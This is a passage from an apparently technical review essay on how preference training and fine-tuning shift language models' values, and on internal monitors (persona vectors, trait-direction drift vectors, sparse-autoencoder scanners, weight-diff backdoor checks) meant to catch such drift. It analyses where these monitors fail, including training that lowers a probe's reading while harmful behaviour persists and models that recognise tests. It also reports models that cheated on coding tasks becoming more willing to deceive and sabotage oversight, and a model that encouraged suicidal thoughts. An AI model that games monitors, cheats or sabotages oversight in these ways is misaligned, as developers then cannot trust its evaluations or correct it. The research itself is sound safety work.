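Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". These are the changes in the probability of a neutral answer after training on UltraFeedback:

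| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Some of these numbers seem too large to call "minimal." The largest is more than half the size of the 0.38 shift from SFT, and all nine have the same sign.

The team thinks the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets often differ in style but not in stance. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they used DPO to favour the supporting answers, support on immigration rose by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO, which penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, left it unchanged. So preference training can change values substantially if the data contains a clear contrast in stance.

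When the team used DPO to favour the opposing answers, which the fine-tuned model rarely gave, the model moved only part of the way towards them. They suggest that DPO's training signal is strongest for answers that already have a high probability under the model. But at the start of DPO, the loss gives every pair of answers the same weight. Some of the difference may be simple arithmetic, since adding 2 to an answer's log-odds raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but a probability of 5% to only 28%.

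Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found larger effects of DPO in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Their longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test. It has 43,960 queries, each of which involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and mental health sensitivity. For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 example answers, ranging from very opposed to very favourable toward each of the two values. A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these examples to decide which value it favoured more. A Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from their games, turns the results into a score $s$ for every value:

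$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Only the differences between scores matter, so this measures each value's priority rather than its strength. If training weakened all the values equally, the ranking would stay the same.

The ranking changed most during DPO and the SFT stage for instruction following, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values, such as age appropriateness and trauma responsiveness, rose during SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples. They fell during DPO, while values such as goal orientation and luxury rose.

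Much of this may be a single change that the test counts many times. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the example answers that most favour the value are mostly refusals, because a model can show the value by declining a request. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the value change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often.

The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to. Olmo's preference data did contain a contrast, but in refusal rather than political opinion. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports examples in it where the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request, and Llama-3.1-8B also became less safe after DPO on this data. The two studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that hardly changed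 stances in the other study, and it became less safe. The comparison isn't clean because the starting models were different, but a model could start helping with dangerous requests without changing its position on abortion. The fall in neutral answers in the table might be the same effect, if some of those answers were refusals.

Olmo 3 became more willing to comply with harmful requests at the same stage where Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that evil persona vectors lost much of their effect on it. Compliance doesn't require malice, so an internal monitor for evil could show an improvement while the model becomes less safe.

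### Predicting the change from the dataset

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the new ranking before any DPO took place. They ran the preferred answer $y_i^{+}$ and the rejected answer $y_i^{-}$ of each training example through the model and subtracted one activation from the other. Then they projected the difference onto a vector $w_j$ for each value, which they had extracted from the test's example answers, and averaged over the dataset:

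$$\hat\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(y_i^{+}) - h(y_i^{-})\big)\cdot w_j = \bar d\cdot w_j$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. The method predicts only the order of the values, from largest gain to largest loss. A positive $\hat\Delta_j$ doesn't necessarily mean that value $j$ will rise, because the vector may include a generic component that many datasets would align with. For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

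The predictions are less impressive if refusal explains most of the change, because the method then mainly has to predict whether refusals will become more or less common. A random guess would be right half the time, and a correct one would produce a high correlation across the 265 values. The value vectors also came from the same test that measured the outcome, so they may share some of its quirks. For some models, the method predicted better than refusal alone could, which suggests it also detects something else.

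The activations were most useful when the data looked harmless. Training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. A text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a vector, could not predict this drop from the code, but the activations predicted it moderately well. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets in general, however, text embeddings did better than activations.

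Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used vectors that did not come from the test. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. Then they measured how training on each value changed the others. If $a$ is the share of test scenarios in which a model favours a value before training and $a'$ the share afterwards, the effect is

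$$G = \begin{cases}(a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a'\ge a\\ (a'-a)/a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap. The similarity between two values' activation vectors predicted these effects with a correlation of up to 0.45, while the similarity between their written descriptions reached only 0.05. Spillover from one value to another thus seems to depend on how the model represents the values in use, which their names reveal poorly. The result is not directly comparable with 0.741, because this task covers every combination of a trained value and another value instead of one ranking for one dataset.

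Bhalla and colleagues report a much closer fit between predicted and observed changes. They compared the sparse autoencoder features of preferred and rejected answers, then checked which features became more common in the model's own answers after DPO. Across groups of related features, predictions from this comparison accounted for 90% of the variance in the observed change. The figure was 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. Many of the features concern formatting and tone. They measured the change on prompts from the training dataset, so the results don't show how well the predictions extend to new situations.

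### Where the prediction fails

Sun and colleagues' formula averages the whole dataset into one vector. That explains why 1% of the data gave similar predictions, but it also means the method can miss a change that affects only some prompts. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind *Anatomy of Post-Training*, reports for example that DPO left sycophancy roughly unchanged overall but caused the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

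The method also ignores how the model itself would have answered. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make Olmo safer, but Olmo became less safe. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* attributes this to the preferred answers still being much less safe than Olmo's own. For example, on an invented safety scale from 0 to 10, a rejected answer might score 1, the preferred answer 3 and the model's usual answer 8. The preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, but imitating it would lower the model's score by 5.

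For SFT data, which has no rejected answers, the method subtracts the model's natural answer from the example answer. This subtraction failed for two of Olmo's SFT stages. The researchers suggest that natural answers may be a poor reference point when the starting model is a base model or when training overwrites much of its earlier behaviour.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports training Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeating the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The average difference between the preferred and rejected answers is the same size in both cases, but the swapped version, which favoured refusals, changed the values more and in a more predictable way. Training strengthened the tendencies that SFT had produced more easily than it reversed them. The method can't predict this because it compares values with one another and does not estimate how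 far any of them will move. The paper describes its results on prediction as "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that its approximations may be too simple.

### Tracing a change back to its data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method for finding the training examples responsible for a change in behaviour that has already happened. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The model still refused harmful requests without such an instruction.

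For 150 such prompts, the researchers subtracted the activations for the old model's refusal from those for the new model's answer, and averaged the differences into one vector. For each of the 378,000 training examples, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the examples by the cosine similarity between this difference and the vector. In the highest-ranked examples, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

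The researchers repeated DPO with altered data to test whether these examples caused the behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 examples reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78%. The data came from 20 language models, and leaving out the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%. Retraining on altered data is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. The method cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language model judge, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number of examples.

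This method can explain a problem only in a model that already has it. It also doesn't explain why the examples that taught compliance had more influence than those that taught refusal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that some example will always rank highest for any behaviour. A list of influential examples therefore doesn't predict what the dataset as a whole will teach.

### How small a drift can a behavioural test detect?

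Behavioural tests also need checking before they can serve as a standard for internal monitors. Kaplan started with a *null test*, in which each model answers all the questions twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the classifier, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better classifier does. The smallest drift the test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

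By the same rule, 50 questions per topic could reliably detect a shift in stance of about 0.12 if the change varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is only a guess. Several changes in the table for preference training are close to that limit, so they are weak evidence for or against drift.

The table gives more results from Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice. Every row but the last shows the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct advice. The last row shows the internal reading for power-seeking in Qwen, as a percentage of its shift in the fully harmful version.

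| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

A series like this shows how much harmful training a test can miss, which comparing only the two extremes would not show. Whether a test detects a change also depends on its questions. In a preliminary run, self-interest shifted by about 18 points in the fully harmful model, but even there the average over seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear change.

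Kaplan criticises internal methods, including persona vectors and trait-space monitoring, for reporting no null test, no behavioural measurements across a series of doses and no calibrated scorer. Nghiem and colleagues did compare harmful with harmless training, which answers part of the criticism, but Kaplan's own results suggest that the rest is justified. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, even though correct advice did not make the model less aligned on self-interest. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed differed by up to about 20% of the full shift, while changing the sample of prompts altered the readings by only 1 to 3%. Error bars that reflect only prompt sampling would therefore make an internal monitor look far more precise than it is.

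Kaplan's calibration is limited too. It covers two small models, with only one training run for most doses, and reviewers checked the main classifier on 60 answers.

### Drift or a different prompt?

A change in the prompt can look like a change in values. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to shift how eight models rank values, using six methods that included direct instructions, persuasion and assigned personas. Rankings shifted much more in large models than in small ones. Larger models may follow such prompts better, so the result doesn't show that their values are less stable when nobody is trying to change them.

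Not every prompt has this effect. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation before each question, as if Qwen had written them, Qwen's answers about self-interest changed by less than one percentage point. But reasoning was on in this experiment, and that setting also hid most of the drift caused by fine-tuning.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares shifts from training with shifts from prompting and identifies cases where training has a much larger effect. The same comparison would be useful for monitoring. If a few ordinary rewordings of the prompt change a model's ranking as much as a new checkpoint does, the difference between checkpoints is poor evidence of value drift. A match between that difference and an internal reading would then be little evidence that the monitor works.

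## Can internal directions reveal value drift while training is under way?

A training monitor takes an internal reading at each checkpoint and raises an alarm when the reading suggests that the model's behaviour has worsened. Most monitors tested so far use directions that researchers extracted before training began, which lets the monitors measure every checkpoint along the same axes.

### Persona vectors as monitors

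*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers extracted each direction from a model's answers to the same questions, first when told to show the trait and then when told to avoid it. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a range of datasets and measured how far each model had moved along each direction. This movement correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait.

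A trait also correlated with movement along the vectors for other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86. A shift along the evil vector is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that the model has become evil rather than, say, sycophantic. A developer also can't use a correlation alone to decide how large a shift should stop a training run. When Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the evil vector and used it as an alarm, it missed 3.7% of the checkpoints that misbehaved, but it also flagged 25.5% of those that did not.

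### Persona vectors as data filters

The same vectors can flag training data before anyone trains on it. For a prompt $x$, Chen and colleagues compared the activations for the training answer $y$ with those for the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$I(x,y) = v\cdot\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)$$

Sun and colleagues later used the same subtraction for SFT data. An example with a high score should push the model toward the trait.

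Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed what this formula leaves out. They started from influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change some outcome. The outcome is usually the model's error on a test answer, but they replaced it with the activation along a concept direction $v$. If we ignore the curvature of the training loss, the size of the influence is

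$$I_v \approx v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^\top\, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations, and each $J$ describes how the activations for a text change with the model's parameters. Replacing the product of the two $J$ matrices with the identity matrix leaves $v\cdot g$, which Kowal and colleagues argue is roughly proportional to the formula of Chen and colleagues.

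The product of the matrices describes how much an update that changes activations on the training example also changes them on the test prompt. Leaving it out means assuming that every change carries over fully to every prompt. That is a large assumption for emergent misalignment, where the puzzle is why training on insecure code affects answers about unrelated subjects.

The shortcut still works fairly well. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. The full method reduced evil answers the most on all four. The shortcuts did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings and were much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the subtraction, and 57 with a simpler version that uses only the training answer's activation.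 The simpler version can give high scores to examples that already resemble the model's own answers, and training on those would change the model little. Real datasets are harder to filter, because harmful examples usually make up much less than half of the data.

### Seven directions instead of one

Nghiem and colleagues replaced the single persona vector with directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two groups of 150 inputs, scaled to length 1. To choose the layer, they steered the model at several layers and picked one where its answers changed strongly but stayed coherent.

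The directions then stay fixed, and the change $\Delta s_t$ along each direction $t$ comes from the same 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, such as a request to explain backpropagation or a question about a friend's betrayal. Because typical activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80 between models, the team divided by the length of the original average activation:

$$\Delta p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)}\rVert}\Big(\Delta s_1^{(k)},\ \Delta s_2^{(k)},\ \dots,\ \Delta s_7^{(k)}\Big)$$

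They call this list of seven numbers the drift vector.

To connect drift vectors to behaviour, the team fine-tuned four instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints, and the model answered 72 open-ended questions at each one. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the team called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, a fifth misaligned answer is enough to change a checkpoint's label from safe to dangerous, so the labels are noisy near the threshold.

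The team calibrated the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful compliance, and school mathematics. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the drift vector. They then tested it on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations.

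### One main axis of drift

Across the 48 calibration runs, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the final drift vectors. Most runs moved along it toward less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Leaving out any one dataset barely changed the axis, which always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 with the original.

Some of the 78.6% arises because the seven directions overlap. For example, honesty and harmlessness point partly the same way, so almost any movement along one also shows up on the other. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced each run's drift with random drift of the same size, the main axis still accounted for at least 54.5% of the variance in 5% of the simulations. After they removed the overlap mathematically, the main axis accounted for 56.9% across all the models and for 67 to 98% within each one. This suggests that there is a shared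 pattern of drift, but 78.6% overstates how much of it training produced.

A model's position along this axis is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on misinformation gave 29.2%. The two runs moved differently on the individual traits, which is why the monitor uses all seven.

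### How well the monitor worked

The new datasets produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares this monitor with others that were calibrated on the same four datasets but used different information.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
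|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven axes of greatest drift in the raw activations | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of the trait directions only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
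| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The choice of directions matters, but the advantage is smaller when measured by AUROC than it appears in the first two columns. The total change in activations, which ignores direction, ranks a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one 96% of the time. It misses so many mainly because the cut-off set on the calibration data doesn't suit the new data.

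The main result also depends on the random forest. A linear model using the same seven directions missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%, and another method based on decision trees missed 2.3% and wrongly flagged 11.6%. The three methods had done about equally well in cross-validation on the calibration data, so a developer could not have known that the random forest would do best.

How well the monitor generalises depends on the dangerous data used to calibrate it. Financial advice and misinformation resemble the harmful medical advice in the calibration set. When the team left medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint and the one for Llama missed 85%. In a later analysis, the team withheld all three datasets of harmful advice but calibrated on a wider range of other data, and the monitors missed only 7.6% of the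 dangerous advice checkpoints. When the team also removed a dataset of reckless stories about extreme sports, the monitors missed 68%, because three of the four models then had almost no dangerous checkpoints for calibration. Calibration apparently needs plenty of dangerous examples, but they don't have to be on the subject being tested.

The names of the directions shouldn't be taken literally either. A monitor using only three of the seven directions (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) made the same decisions as the full monitor, and one using honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. The honesty direction probably responds to the general change that harmful fine-tuning causes, so an alarm from it doesn't show that the model has started to lie. Nghiem and colleagues likewise describe the seven directions as a joint coordinate system, not as probes for separate traits.

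### What an alarm is worth

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the run crossed the behavioural threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the team measured checkpoints ten steps apart. The monitor is mainly useful for choosing which checkpoints deserve a full behavioural test.

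How useful it is for this depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. They made up 46% of the test set, but a developer who isn't trying to produce misaligned models should see far fewer. Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous and a developer monitors 10,000. The monitor will flag about 98 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.982\times 0.01}{0.982\times 0.01 + 0.020\times 0.99} \approx 0.33$$

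If 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous, only a third of the alarms are real. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the share falls to about 5%. An evil persona vector that flags 25.5% of safe checkpoints would be right in fewer than 4% of its alarms, even at the 1 in 100 rate.

A monitor can save a lot of work even if two in three of its alarms are false. The developer in the example would run the expensive behavioural test on 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and would miss about two dangerous ones. It would be much worse to use the monitor to stop training automatically at every alarm.

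The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is 0.4% to 4.4%, so in the example anywhere from 18% to 71% of the alarms would be real. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed safe produced no false alarms, but they all used the number sequences, and zero in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22% per run. Checkpoints from the same run are similar, so testing more of them adds much less information than testing more runs.

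### Harmless drift and the need to recalibrate

Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause a lot of drift. To test for this, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt used for the reckless stories about extreme sports. They trained the four models on one version or the other. Harmless training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitors still separated the two fairly well, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

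This is the best evidence that the monitor detects more than the amount of training, because only the content of the answers differed. The monitor did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. A developer who looks at only one trait can easily mistake harmless specialisation for drift, as Kaplan's power-seeking readings also showed.

Changing the training setup causes larger problems:

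| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and method | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B), without recalibration | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, without recalibration | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, recalibrated | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | 0.0% |

With full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, the drift reached its final size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. After that, the amount of drift no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it predicted too little misalignment. A lower threshold would have cut the share of cases it missed to 8.9%, but the team could find that threshold only by looking at the test results.

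Long training runs can cause false alarms even when the data is harmless. During training on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, an alarm based only on the distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Accounting for the number of training steps and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data solved most of this problem. The new alarm flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless checkpoints in any model and missed no dangerous ones.

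The last row of the table is the most worrying. The monitor can't detect misalignment that the starting model already has, because it measures only change since the start of training. Recalibration didn't help much, because the new monitor flagged every checkpoint at any threshold between 5% and 15%. A developer who resets the baseline at each training stage could miss a problem from an earlier stage.

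Even rewording the prompts used to extract the directions raised the missed share from 1.8% to 8.8%. The AUROC barely changed, which again suggests that the ranking is more stable than the threshold.

### Detecting a small share of harmful data

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, makes a much stronger claim: that internal readings can detect fine-tuning data of which only 1% is harmful, when the answers still look normal. The method needs no harmful examples and no trait directions. It subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder:

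$$S(x) = \big\lVert \text{Dec}\big(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)))\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The encoder (Enc) splits the difference into features, the mask removes those that Parekh associates with writing style, and the decoder (Dec) turns the rest back into an activation. A high average score over 10 to 30 prompts indicates contamination. The method still requires a clean fine-tuned model for comparison.

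In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 at every share of harmful data from 1% to 20%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens at the same rates gave about 0.5, which suggests that the score doesn't respond to just any added data. The AUROC was lower in other settings, at about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B with 5% harmful data and 0.82 to 0.86 when Parekh trained the Qwen model with a small LoRA adapter. The largest model in the study has about 2 billion parameters.

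The perfect scores are difficult to explain. If the method measures harmful content, the gap between clean and contaminated models should grow with the amount of it. But the gap was 3.28 standard deviations at 1%, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh also gives a formula for the detection limit, which assumes that the average score rises by an amount $c$ per unit of contamination $r$ and varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. Rearranged, it is

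$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,r}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right)$$

With Parekh's values for the Qwen model, $c\approx 25$ and $\sigma = 0.59$, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.62 at 1% contamination and 0.54, barely better than guessing, at the stated detection limit of 0.3%. Something other than the amount of harmful data probably separates the models in this experiment.

The claim that behaviour shows no harm below 7.5% contamination is also weak, because the behavioural comparison used only 30 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would give none in about one such test in five. In another experiment, Parekh suppressed 16 features in a model with 5% contamination and reduced its harm rate from 70% to 10%. The starting rate of 70% is hard to reconcile with the absence of visible harm at that contamination level, unless the two experiments used very different prompts.

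Kaplan used a different method and model, but the readings are still a useful comparison. When 7.5% of the medical advice was harmful, the readings for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility had moved by at most 1% of their full shift. The harmlessness reading had moved by 23%, but it was the noisiest of the seven. The readings varied so much between random seeds that most of them could not have distinguished the effect of so little harmful advice from chance.

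### Reading the weights

A monitor can also examine the parameters themselves, without choosing any prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weight matrices from those of its fine-tuned version and break each difference into simple parts:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to activations along $v_i$ by writing along $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The strongest parts tend to correspond to behaviours the model has newly learned. Zhong and Raghunathan checked whether activations pointed along these directions in models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches off the model's safety behaviour. This check stopped up to 100% of attacks on these models and wrongly flagged less than 1% of other inputs.

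With this method, nobody has to guess in advance which trait will change. But it finds new behaviours whether or not they are harmful, so someone would still have to judge which ones matter. In commercial instruct models, for example, it revealed training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator.

Fierro and Roger (2026) instead look for one particular change. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, they construct a direction for evil in weight space and measure how closely a fine-tuning update points along it. Kaplan describes their evidence that this detects emergent misalignment as preliminary. Nghiem and colleagues' results give some reason to prefer a method that uses direction, because a monitor that used only the total size of the weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor that used the size of the change in each layer still missed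 17.1%.

### When the harm signal stays intact

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduces AMS, a scanner that checks whether someone has removed a finished model's safety training. AMS measures how many standard deviations separate harmful from harmless content in activation space, and compares the model's refusal direction with the original. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly, but with so few models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The separation correlated only moderately (−0.55) with how often the models complied with harmful requests.

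Base models and some uncensored models showed little separation between harmful and harmless content (0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations), so a threshold caught them. A version of Gemma 2 9B with its refusals removed still separated the two well, but comparing directions revealed that its refusal direction had turned. DarkIdol, an uncensored model, kept both the separation and the direction, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests.

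Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also left the harm signal nearly intact, so a monitor that took AMS readings at every checkpoint would probably miss the same kind of change.

### Warning signs in other behaviour

Another way to get earlier warning is to watch for a milder problem that appears first. In *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, a workshop presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with no errors, mild errors or strong errors. GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers for hallucination and evil every two training steps. In the medical runs with errors, hallucination rose almost immediately and evil followed. These scores measure behaviour, although a hallucination persona vector could in principle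 provide an internal version.

Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints. This can't be the gap between the first signs of each trait, because they also report that evil appeared at steps 14 to 16, which is only the seventh or eighth checkpoint. The lead may refer to later stages of the rise, but a developer who wanted to stop training before any evil answers appeared would have much less time.

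Hallucination can also rise without evil, which makes it a poor warning sign. In the mathematics runs, hallucination scores exceeded 60 out of 100 while evil stayed below 1, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been false. The early rise may only show that training on incorrect answers teaches a model to give incorrect answers.

Some drift may not appear on short, neutral prompts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found that the main axis of difference between roles was how closely they resembled the models' normal assistant persona. In a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from that persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. This was not drift from training, since the model's parameters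 did not change during the conversation, but training could make such shifts more or less likely. Developers could test for that by running the same scripted conversations at every checkpoint. The axis would also help to detect the loss of the assistant persona that accompanied emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments.

### Frontier developers and their own models

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* proposes using internal features as an early-warning system, but doesn't describe this as part of the company's normal training. Wang and colleagues could tell their misaligned models from the aligned ones by how much a feature's average activation changed, even on a single prompt. They also found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. A monitor calibrated on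 openly malicious answers might miss these changes.

Internal readings may be useful when a model can tell that it is being tested. Kaplan recounts, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Nghiem and colleagues read activations on neutral prompts partly to reduce this problem, but they did not test their monitor on models that hide their behaviour or recognise evaluations.

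They also tested it only on supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has yet shown that misalignment from reinforcement learning moves models along the same axis. A monitor could start early in pretraining, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from the earliest available checkpoint of Apertus, 1.4% of the way through. But readings along such early vectors are still untested.

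## Can the same directions be used in training without spoiling the monitor?

Developers could train a model to keep its reading on a harm direction low, but the reading may then stop being trustworthy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The potential benefit is a training signal that doesn't depend on how an answer looks, which could help if a model learns to write acceptable answers without adopting the intended behaviour. Goodfire describes a broader plan, "intentional design", in which developers use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example.

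### Lowering the reading without changing the behaviour

Training against a probe rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, whether or not the behaviour improves. Suppose a probe computes $z = w\cdot h + b$ and classifies a text as harmful when $z$ is above 0, and that harmful texts score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training shifts all the activations so that every score falls by 4, the averages become −2 and −6, and the probe classifies nearly everything as harmless. The gap between the two groups is still 4, so a new probe could separate them as well as before. If later layers compensate for the shift, the model will still write the same harmful answers.

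*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether this happens. It compares a frozen probe, a probe that keeps learning from the model's current activations, and a probe retrained from scratch at every step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a fuller account of the same three regimes. It uses Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the refusal direction removed.

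At each step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\ 1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

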